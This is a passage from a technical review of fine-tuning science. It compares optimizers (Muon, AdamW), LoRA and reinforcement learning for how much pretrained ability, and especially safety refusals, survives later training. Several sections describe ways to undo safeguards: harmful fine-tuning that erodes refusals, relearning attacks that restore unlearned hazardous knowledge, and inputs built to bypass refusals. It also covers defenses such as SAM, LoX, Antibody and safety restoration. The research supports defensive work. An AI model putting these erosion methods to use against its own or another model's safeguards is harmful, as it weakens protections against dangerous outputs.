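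A separate experiment by Liu and colleagues may explain why models learned less with Muon. They trained small models on text after shuffling the words in about half the passages, so the models could learn those passages only by rote. Models trained with Muon predicted the next token of the shuffled text correctly 65% of the time, compared with 56% for AdamW, but did slightly worse on the normal text. Muon may make models memorize faster and learn general patterns more slowly.

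Qu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch disrupts pretrained knowledge. Their measurements suggest that much of the disruption came from how far the weights moved. They chose each optimizer's learning rate for its score on the new task, and Muon's learning rate was five times Adam's. Muon moved the weights 2.4 times as far. If the curvature were equal along both directions, that would do 5.6 times the damage, but general accuracy dropped only 1.2 times as much. The comparison is rough because accuracy is not a quadratic loss, but it gives no sign that Muon's direction was more harmful than Adam's.

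### The September 2026 study of fine-tuning settings

O'Neill and colleagues obtained a different result in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Their main sweep covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, four datasets from business customers, and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples. The analysis included the 970 of 1,008 planned runs that improved on the starting model's loss.

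They also tested whether flatness helps to choose these settings. They measured flatness by the Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, estimated for each finished model on the new task's data. For 220 runs of two models with eight billion weights, they compared the loss and the trace with the scores that a judge model gave the answers. Lower loss went with better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 in the four combinations of model and training method. The trace predicted the scores less well in all four, and in one of them flatter models tended to score worse. Among pairs of runs with nearly equal loss, the flatter model scored better in 57% to 77% of cases, so flatness may carry some information, but too little to be useful for choosing settings.

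Flatness was more closely related than loss was to how much general ability a model kept. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each of four datasets with AdamW and with Muon. They tried several learning rates for each combination and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, which gave eight checkpoints. The two optimizers did about equally well on the customers' tasks. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Muon scored higher on all four datasets, by 9 percentage points on average. Its models were also 1.2 to 2.8 times flatter. Across the eight checkpoints, the rank correlation with the IFEval score was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for loss.

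Eight points are too few to rely on, and a correlation of −0.71 falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold even if the points are independent. The Muon model was the flatter one in every pair, so the data can't separate flatness from anything else that Muon changes. The damage estimate also depends on the curvature of the old task's loss, but the trace describes the new task's loss. In a larger set of runs with one to eight epochs, the correlation between the trace and IFEval at fixed loss was only −0.19.

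### Do the two studies conflict?

| Model and training data | Muon's learning rate relative to Adam's | Muon's distance relative to Adam's | New task | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, customer tasks | about 1/3 | not reported | about equal | Muon 9 points higher |
| Llama 2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 2.4 | Muon 4.3 points lower | Muon 1.4 points lower |
| Llama 2-7B, code | 5 | 2.4 | Muon 1.2 points lower | not reported |
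| Llama 2-7B, general instructions | 2.5 | 0.8 | about equal | not reported separately |

Much of the disagreement could come from step size. Muon's disadvantage disappeared in the last row, where it moved the weights less than Adam did. Qu and colleagues scored that run on common-sense questions, which probably test knowledge from Llama's earlier training as much as what it had just learned.

The learning rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Muon implementations scale the equalized step differently. Qu and colleagues' version includes a factor of 0.2, which makes the typical change to a weight similar to Adam's. O'Neill and colleagues also describe their version as matched to Adam, but the default settings they list show no such factor. Without it, Muon's steps in their best runs would have been about 1.7 times as large as AdamW's, and with it, about a third as large.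 Both ratios are smaller than in the mathematics runs on Llama, where Muon's steps were several times as large as AdamW's.

The runs also differed in length, evaluation, and training data. One epoch on the customer data takes about 310 updates, while the mathematics run took about 3,100. IFEval requires a model to write answers that obey instructions, whereas Qu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. A model had drafted the answers in the customer data and revised them until they passed an automatic check, and a model may need to change less to imitate such text.

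Step size can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on similar mathematics data at several learning rates, and AdamW had the best trade-off across the whole range. Most of the evidence favours AdamW for AdamW-pretrained models. The exception is the result for Qwen3-8B, a single model with one selected run per optimizer and dataset. Anyone using Muon for a later run should at least tune its learning rate separately and record how far the weights move.

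### How LoRA limits an update

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The output of the added part, sBAx, depends on the input x only through its components along eight directions, given by the eight rows of A.

Training normally starts with B at zero and A random. The gradient for A is then zero, so only B moves at first. With plain gradient descent, the first change to the full matrix is

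−ηs²GAᵀA,

which is the full gradient step restricted to eight random input directions. A random old input would have only about 0.2% of its squared length in those directions. The protection weakens as A learns, because A turns towards inputs that the new task uses, and old behaviours may use them too.

A low-rank update can be large, since a matrix of rank one can have entries of any size. LoRA's higher learning rates partly offset its restrictions. In the main sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In their runs with more epochs, the two methods lost similar amounts of instruction-following ability.

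*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) popularised the view that LoRA preserves old abilities better than full fine-tuning but learns less. Liu and colleagues reproduced this result on Llama-2-7B when they gave each method the learning rate that worked best on the new task. In their GPT-2 experiments, they compared saved checkpoints across all learning rates and found that, for every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks also gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting. LoRA may therefore forget less in ordinary use mainly because it makes conservative training the default.

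The effect of rank also depends on the optimizer. When Qu and colleagues varied the rank at a fixed learning rate, forgetting rose steadily with rank under Adam. Under Muon, it fell until the rank reached about 32 to 64 and then rose faster than under Adam, so the lowest rank does not always cause the least forgetting.

### New dominant directions

LoRA can also add directions that the pretrained matrix did not have. Suppose a matrix stretches three perpendicular directions by 4, 3 and 0.1. A rank-one update of length 5 along the third direction raises its stretch to 5.1, making the weakest direction the strongest. An update of the same length spread evenly over all three directions changes the stretches to 6.9, 5.9 and 3.0, which keeps their order.

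*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) calls these new directions intruder dimensions. They are singular vectors that rank near the top of the fine-tuned matrix but resemble none of those in the original, and LoRA often produced them. Shrinking them after training barely changed performance on the new task but substantially lowered the loss on pretraining text, which is good evidence that they caused some of the forgetting. They may also explain why Springer and colleagues' overlap score failed under LoRA.

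After a single task, LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning. When the researchers trained models on several tasks in sequence, the intruder dimensions accumulated and LoRA forgot more. For models that go through many stages of post-training, a comparison after one stage could therefore favour the method that forgets more by the end. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* recommends that, if two models perform equally well on the new task, developers choose the one with fewer intruder dimensions. Counting them requires only the weights from before and after training.

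### What this says about refusals

None of these comparisons of Muon and AdamW tested refusals. The closest test was IFEval, since models learn much of their instruction following in post-training, but a model can follow formatting instructions perfectly and still answer a dangerous request. Researchers have compared optimizers for removing knowledge from a model, but that is a different problem.

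There is more evidence on LoRA, but it is mixed. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, LoRA training on mathematics problems left Llama as harmless as before but made Qwen slightly more harmful than full fine-tuning did. Springer and colleagues did not match the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs on training loss.

Muon could damage refusals even when the new task's gradient is weak in the direction they depend on, because its steps are about equally large in the gradient's strong and weak directions. Suppose the gradient has singular values of 100 and 1, and refusals depend on the weaker direction. An SGD step puts about 0.01% of its squared length in that direction, while a Muon step puts half there. If refusals depended on the stronger direction instead, Muon would halve the share of the step that affects them. To find out which case is more common, researchers could fine-tune one chat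 model with both optimizers at several learning rates, then compare refusals at matched loss and at equal distance from the starting weights.

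## Training a behaviour so that it lasts

A developer who releases a model's weights, or hands them to another team, cannot choose the settings of the later run but can choose how to install the behaviour. If the damage is about ½‖Δ‖²κ, a behaviour should last longer when training leaves the model in a region where the behaviour's loss has low curvature.

Let τ be the most damage the developer will accept. The weights can then move a distance of

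r = √(2τ/κ).

With τ set to a KL divergence of 0.02, as before, this radius is 0.02 when κ is 100 and 0.2 when κ is 1. How much extra training the larger radius allows depends on how the weights move. At a fixed learning rate, covering ten times the distance takes ten times as many steps if the weights move in a straight line, and a hundred times as many if they drift randomly. If curvature coupling drives the movement, distance grows as t², so it takes only about three times as many.

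The formula assumes that the curvature stays constant. This is doubtful for refusals, because Guo and colleagues saw part of a flattened refusal loss become sharp again within 100 ordinary examples.

### Removing knowledge with different optimizers

The closest tests of optimizer choice come from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book. The usual objective is the sum of a "forget" loss, which falls as the model gets worse on the unwanted material, and a "retain" loss on everything else. The behaviour that should last is the absence of this knowledge, but further training can quickly bring the knowledge back, sometimes with a few dozen examples.

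In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the optimizer while keeping the objective fixed. They ranked optimizers by how much information each uses. Sophia estimates curvature, Adam uses gradients, signAdam and signSGD keep only the sign of each weight's update, and zeroth-order methods use no gradients at all. In one set of experiments, they removed the Harry Potter books from a model with seven billion weights, then either rounded its weights to 4 bits or trained it for 100 steps on some of the removed text.

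The table shows results for one forget loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers. Successful removal gives low scores in the first three columns, and a useful model has high scores in the last two.

| Optimizer | Book knowledge after removal | Book knowledge after retraining | Word-for-word recall after rounding | Other knowledge after removal | Other knowledge after retraining |
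|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 59.4 | 36.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| signAdam | 0 | 25.8 | 30.7 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| signSGD | 0 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 23.9 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

With Adam, retraining nearly erased the effect of removal, since even the original model scored only 36.8 after the same retraining. The sign-based optimizers did better here, but Lang and colleagues found that these optimizers beat Adam only occasionally across all the retraining tests. They compared Sophia only on rounding, where it was less robust than Adam.

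The hybrid method alternates blocks of Adam steps with blocks of zeroth-order steps (20 of each on the books data) and ends with a zeroth-order block. It was the only method whose removal fully survived both tests. It took 21.9 minutes, compared with 18.9 for Adam.

The hybrid model did less well on a second dataset of BBC news articles. With NPO, it still scored 35.9 on the removed articles before retraining and 32.0 afterwards, against 48.2 and 50.0 for Adam. With a different forget loss, its score on the removed articles rose to 40.0 after retraining. Its score on other knowledge had already fallen to 29.2 before retraining, compared with 46.0 under Adam.

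Low scores after retraining can also come from general damage to the model. During retraining, the zeroth-order model's score on knowledge unrelated to the books fell from 36.6 to 21.1. In a separate test of removing hazardous biology knowledge by scrambling the model's internal representations, average scores on three general benchmarks were 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with zeroth-order steps alone.

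### Does random smoothing explain the result?

For a loss f, the zeroth-order estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [f(θ + μuᵢ) − f(θ − μuᵢ)]/(2μ) × uᵢ.

Here the uᵢ are q random directions and μ sets the size of the test moves. Lang and colleagues point out that, on average, this estimate is proportional to the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of f over random moves around θ. To second order, smoothing adds ½μ² times the average of uᵀHu, which penalizes curvature. This would give zeroth-order training an implicit bias towards flat regions.

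The size of the penalty depends on the length of the random directions. Suppose a model has seven billion weights, its Hessian's eigenvalues add up to 100,000, and μ is 0.001. If each entry of the random direction u is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the penalty is 0.05. If u has length 1, the penalty is about 7 × 10⁻¹². Lang and colleagues used directions of length 1 because this made unlearning more stable. Unless their software rescales these directions, the smoothing is far too weak to explain the result.

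How far the weights moved may explain some of this. For the zeroth-order and hybrid runs, the learning-rate search covered 0.00001 to 0.00005, compared with 0.000005 to 0.00001 for the first-order runs, and training lasted up to 1,000 steps. Sign-based steps also move every weight by the full learning rate, whereas Adam often moves weights less. Larger changes are more likely to survive rounding, however flat the loss is. If the rounding levels are 0.01 apart, a weight that unlearning has moved by 0.001 has about a 90% chance of rounding to the same value as before unlearning.

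Blends of the Adam and signAdam models scored roughly the same as the models themselves, but blends of the Adam and zeroth-order models did not. Lang and colleagues conclude that zeroth-order training reaches a separate basin. The blends are some evidence for this, but they don't establish that the new basin is flatter.

They did not test Muon. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes Muon as a matrix counterpart of signSGD, but this resemblance alone is a weak reason to expect removals made with Muon to last.

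### Preparing for the worst small change

Random smoothing protects against the average nearby change to the weights, while sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) protects against the worst one. SAM reduced forgetting when used in pretraining, and *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) also applies it to unlearning, using it on the forget loss ℓ_f but not on the retain loss. To first order, this adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖ to the forget loss, where ρ is the size of the weight change that SAM guards against. The method therefore penalizes the slope of the forget loss, which later training would climb to recover the knowledge.

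They removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model with seven billion weights using NPO, then retrained it on 20 or 60 of the removed examples. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, before retraining.

| Removal method | Before retraining | 20 examples, one epoch | 20 examples, three epochs | 60 examples, one epoch | MMLU |
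|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
| With random smoothing | 26 | 35 | 58 | 59 | 41 |
| With a curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 48 | 57 | 43 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 57 | 60 | 46 |

SAM slowed the return of the removed knowledge and lowered the MMLU score by 2 points, but training on more examples still restored most of the knowledge. Random smoothing and weight averaging helped after one epoch on 20 examples, but much less after three. SAM worked with a radius ρ of 0.01, but had little effect at 0.001 and interfered with the removal at 0.1.

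Later comparisons are less favourable to SAM. In tests by Lang and colleagues, SAM lowered the book-knowledge score after retraining from 34.8 to 22.5, but the news score only from 50.0 to 47.6. With the other forget loss, SAM raised the news score from 48.2 to 51.3. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports small and inconsistent gains from SAM, and larger gains from a method that works on the model's internal representations.

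### Is removed knowledge a fair stand-in for refusals?

A few examples can bring back knowledge that a model seemed to have lost, and a few safety examples can bring back refusals, so training often suppresses these abilities without erasing them.

But unlearning succeeds if the model does badly on a topic, even if its answers become incoherent, while a model that refuses properly must recognise dangerous requests, decline them clearly and still help with everything else. Most unlearning tests also retrain on the removed material, which directly counteracts the removal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contain answers to dangerous requests. However, Fan and colleagues found that SAM also helped when they retrained on unrelated news, mathematics and film-review data, which is closer to how models trained to refuse are usually fine-tuned.

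Character probably resembles removed knowledge less than refusals do. It affects nearly every answer, so training on any later dataset written in a different voice works against it. None of these experiments measured character, and Lang and colleagues list safety alignment among the areas they did not study. The nearest case is *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026). It uses SAM to train image-and-text models to stop hallucinating, and hallucination is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge.

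### Flattening the harmful loss

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests flattening directly on refusals, but it flattens a different loss, the loss on harmful answers. During safety training, the researchers added a penalty on how far one small step could lower that loss. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% school mathematics and 20% harmful. The penalty reduced the harmful-response rate from 23.9% to 13.0% and raised mathematics accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%. Adding a further refusal term to the safety training and giving suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning brought the harmful-response rate down to 1.2%. The full method's protection weakened sharply at a learning rate of 0.0001. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, ordinary safety training already kept the rate at 2.1%, so these experiments provide little evidence about later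 training on harmless data.

The one-number refusal model shows why the choice of loss matters. At a refusal probability p of 0.99, the refusal loss is nearly flat, but the loss on a harmful answer, −log(1 − p), has a slope of p with respect to the log-odds z, close to its maximum of 1. Training on harmful examples therefore pushes against a very confident refusal with nearly full strength. If z depends on a weight w as z = cw, the slope of the harmful loss with respect to w is cp and the curvature of the refusal loss is c²p(1 − p), so halving c halves the slope and quarters the curvature. Making refusals less sensitive to the weights helps against both kinds of change, while making them more confident mainly reduces the curvature.

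Shrinking harmful gradients may offer less protection under Adam than under plain gradient descent. If the gradients become 100 times smaller, plain gradient descent learns from them 100 times more slowly, but Adam divides its updates by recent gradient size, which cancels most of the reduction. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a removal method designed to slow relearning by gradient descent. On an image generator retrained with Adam, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. In a mixed dataset, however, harmless examples supply most of the gradient that Adam divides by, so small harmful gradients stay relatively small. This may be why *Antibody* worked with AdamW.

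Much of the same team also studied another proposed defence, which makes the harmful loss curve far more steeply in some directions than in others, forcing gradient descent to move slowly. If the curvatures are 100 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step removes all the error in the steep direction but only 1% in the shallow one. The defence therefore gives no protection when most of the harmful learning lies in the steep direction. To address this, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines uneven curvature with small gradients. The paper reports better resistance in large language models, including in runs on harmful data alone, although its theory covers only gradient descent on a strongly convex loss.

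### Extending the safety update

Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, needs no further training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, find the few strongest directions in the difference, and push the model further along them:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α Proj_k(ΔW),

where Proj_k keeps the k strongest directions. In their main experiment on Llama-2-7B, k was 6 and α was 1.25, which multiplied that part of the safety update by 2.25. If safety training moved the model from 0 to 1 along such a direction, LoX moves it to 2.25. A later run that moves it back by 0.8 then leaves it at 1.45 instead of 0.2.

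The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered after a later training run. The last column shows the results of mixing a few safety examples into that run's data, an alternative for developers who control the run.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX | Safety examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 | 0 |
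| Openly harmful answers | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.6 points after the first run and did not reduce helpfulness on Dolly. The benefit varied between models. In two versions of Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca, LoX reduced harmful answers only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. In a Llama model with about a third as much safety training, it increased harmful answers from 69.3% to 81.3% after a later run designed to change the model's identity. Extrapolating too far also produced nonsense, and one Mistral model needed α reduced to 0.5.

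Perin and colleagues attribute LoX's success to moving the model from a narrow valley to a flatter zone. But their map plots the rate of harmful responses, which looks flat wherever the model is far from the point at which it starts to comply with harmful requests. LoX may therefore work by increasing this margin, without changing how sensitive refusals are to each weight.

### Steering the later run, or repairing it

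A developer who does control the later run can also change its path. As a first step, *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction that improved the task with the direction that made harmful answers more likely relative to safe ones. Their cosine similarity was above 0.3 in many layers and epochs, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to zero. This suggests that ordinary training can weaken refusals through direct overlap, even before curvature coupling turns the gradient.

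At each step, SAP estimates a small harmful weight change. It then adjusts the model's internal activations slightly so that this change would increase the loss on the new task, and computes the real update with the adjustment in place. Averaged over three models, the harmful-response rate was 32.5% before fine-tuning. It fell to 23.1% with SAP and rose to 37.4% with standard fine-tuning, with similar task performance, so SAP did more than preserve the models' existing refusals. SAP needs pairs of safe and harmful answers throughout the run, and each step requires several gradient calculations instead of one.

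Repair comes after the run. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* changes the weights by approximately

Δ = H_task⁻¹ ∇L_harm,

where H_task is the curvature of the loss on the data to keep and L_harm is the loss on harmful answers. Suppose the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two weights, and the harmful loss has a slope of 1 along both. The formula gives a step of (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful loss by 1.01 at a task cost of about 0.5. Moving both weights equally to get the same rise would cost about 12.9. After Llama-3.1 8B trained on Dolly with LoRA, this repair reduced its harmful-response rate from 25.5% to 3.0%, while its loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.3.

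The repair also widened the safety basin of a Qwen model. Its VISAGE score, which averages safety over random weight changes, rose from 21.1 to 56.1. But safety under random changes is weak evidence of safety under a change chosen to do harm. Given inputs designed to bypass its refusals, the repaired Llama model gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

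## When the later run is reinforcement learning

Most of the later runs described so far used supervised fine-tuning. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, coding and tool use, and it usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers very little. Another is that its weight updates fall in less sensitive parts of the weight matrices.

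### A different optimization problem

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The answers come from a fixed dataset. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, use nearly the same expression,

−A(x, y) log π(y|x),

but the model writes the answers itself, and a number A, the advantage, weights each one. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each prompt several times. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of five answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 2 and that of each wrong answer is −0.5. If all five are wrong, the prompt teaches the model nothing. The signal is noisy, because it depends on which answers the model happened to write.

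Many methods also limit how much the model can change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a word's probability far in one round of updates. A KL penalty lowers the reward by β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best model under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Learning rates are often low, too. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.000001, a twentieth of the standard rate in Kim and colleagues' Dolly experiments.

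Even without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, reinforcement learning may have an implicit bias towards it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If each round of training exactly fits the answers that earned a reward, the correct answers end with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their 3:1 ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use the rarer correct answer raises that answer's probability to 1. Both models are always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers, is 0.92 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

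### How much less it forgets

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a larger model. The table shows how many percentage points two chat models gained on the new task and lost on average on the other tests, which included two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
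|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

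Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting mainly because it used on-policy data, meaning answers from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model rewrote at the start of each epoch also caused little or no forgetting, whereas fine-tuning on answers written once by the starting model still caused a lot. Removing the KL penalty left the balance between gain and loss about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's advantage estimate, produced smaller gains but also little forgetting.

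Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, the model began to lose old behaviour under reinforcement learning when the new task was far from anything it already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks models that lose the ability to solve some prompts during a GRPO run. Replaying earlier successful answers preserved more of the solutions.

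### Forgetting and KL divergence

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal claim that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved, regardless of the training method. They measure this change as the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, averaged over the new task's prompts, so a developer can compute it without data on old behaviours.

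"RL's Razor" trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of training settings and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more general ability than supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so smaller steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. None of the tests of old abilities measured refusals.

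The comparison of other predictors used a small network that first learned to classify clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many solutions were equally good. The network was then trained further on digits alone, in about 500 runs per method, to measure what it forgot about clothing.

| Predictor | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
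|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model to new model | 96% |
| KL divergence, new model to starting model | 93% |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

The Fisher-weighted change resembles the second-order damage estimate, and Shenfeld and colleagues computed it from the old task's inputs. It may have done worse because the runs went beyond the range where a quadratic approximation works. If they used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as is common, that would have added error.

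In the same network, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the model learns to give, so supervised fine-tuning could share it if the training answers were close enough to the model's own. *RL's Razor* also proves that policy gradients reach the nearest perfect solution, as in the three-answer example. But the proof assumes that each round fits the rewarded answers almost exactly and that the model meets conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. Ordinary gradient steps tend to favour whichever correct answer is already more common.

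*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests why training on correct examples can harm a model. In its linear model, supervised fine-tuning also fits the style of the examples, which can change how the model distinguishes between meanings. A reward that ignores style does not push the model to fit it.

### Where KL divergence falls short

Other experiments support the KL account less strongly. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general-knowledge questions, training on the starting model's own correct answers produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's (39 compared with 48), but a greater loss on other tests (34.6 points compared with 28.9). With GRPO, the divergence was 4 and the loss was 0.3 points.

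The result for the model's own answers is also hard for the theory to explain. Keeping only the starting model's correct answers gives the always-correct target closest to that model, so training on them should change it little. But each prompt had at most five such answers, and the model saw them twice at a learning rate of 0.0001. It may have moved well past the intended target by memorizing this small sample. Sampling fresh answers during training would prevent this, because the model would not be repeatedly fitting the same few.

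*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, based on only six runs per model and dataset.

A small KL divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, because a model can answer mathematics questions almost as before and still respond very differently to dangerous requests. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the loss on an old task with Pinsker's inequality, which was used earlier to limit the change in a refusal rate, but this requires the divergence on the old task's own prompts. Divergence adds up along an answer, so an average of 0.0001 per token over 400 tokens totals 0.04, which limits the fall in the success rate to 14 percentage points. Someone worried about refusals should therefore measure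 KL divergence on harmful requests as well as on the new task.

### Three gates on a weight update

Zhu and colleagues examine the weights instead of the answers. They explain the small visible changes left by reinforcement learning with three "gates".

The first is a limit on KL divergence. If a small step changes the model's answers by a divergence of at most K, and the Fisher information is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the step's length is at most about

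√(2K/μ).

This is the damage estimate in reverse. With K = 0.0002, the weights can move 0.02 if μ is 1, and 0.2 if μ is 0.01. Even without an explicit penalty, on-policy training and clipping keep each step's divergence small. But this limit applies to each step separately and is measured on prompts from the new task, so it doesn't cap the total change in a model's refusals.

The second gate is the shape of the pretrained model. A small update can rotate a weight matrix's dominant directions, those with the largest singular values, only slightly. If the gap between two neighbouring singular values is 1 and the update's largest singular value is 0.1, the directions above the gap rotate by less than 6 degrees. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also steers updates away from the dominant directions, into regions of low curvature.

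The third gate is numerical precision. Many models store weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight of that size typically has to move about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 60 Adam steps in the same direction. The training software accumulates smaller movements at higher precision, but they don't show up in a comparison of the stored weights.

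### What the weights show

In published checkpoints, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also rotated the dominant directions less and barely altered the singular values. This was true even for a pair of Qwen3-14B models matched on mathematics performance.

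Five reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model changed similar sets of weights, although they used different data and algorithms. In one layer's matrices, the weights changed by both runs in a pair averaged 55 to 60% of those changed by at least one, compared with 37 to 47% for unrelated sets of the same size. Rotating and reordering parts of a model before training, without changing its outputs, reduced the overlap with an ordinary run to chance in the altered layers. This is good evidence that the starting weights influence where updates go.

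The evidence about low curvature is weaker. Measuring curvature directly took too much compute, so Zhu and colleagues instead tracked "principal weights", the weights whose entries are largest in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than chance would predict. But principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounding hides more movement in large weights than in small ones, so rounding could produce some of this pattern. A training experiment avoids that problem. Updating only the principal weights worked worst, while updating the non-principal weights together with the smallest weights came close to full training.

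The apparent sparsity does not itself protect a model. It largely disappeared at a higher learning rate, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in 32-bit precision removed it without changing performance. Supervised runs can also look sparse. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed a collection of models in which one supervised model had 60% of its weights unchanged, a larger share than in one of the reinforcement learning models.

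### Are the two accounts compatible?

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a small change in a model's answers and a small rotation of its weight matrices can happen together. Zhu and colleagues build on the KL account in their first gate and add a claim about where the remaining weight changes occur.

The two papers differ more on what would help a forecaster. In the experiments for *RL's Razor*, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than any measure of weight change tested. *The Path Not Taken* has no results on forgetting or safety, so it cannot show that avoiding the dominant directions preserves old behaviours. It also compares published models whose learning rates and amounts of training differed, so a supervised run with equally small steps might leave a similar pattern. A test would require matching supervised and reinforcement learning runs on new-task performance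 and on how far the weights moved, then measuring refusals.

For now, KL divergence predicts general forgetting better than the weight measurements do, but those measurements help explain how a long run can change so little.

### Small updates can still merge badly

Developers sometimes average the weights of separately trained models to combine their skills. Wu, Li and colleagues tried to merge two 7-billion-weight models trained with reinforcement learning. Every standard merging method they tried lowered accuracy on school mathematics below the average of the two models, even though sparse updates have fewer chances to conflict. Merging two supervised models improved accuracy, but that pair started from low accuracy, which left more room for improvement, and the comparison used only one pair of each kind.

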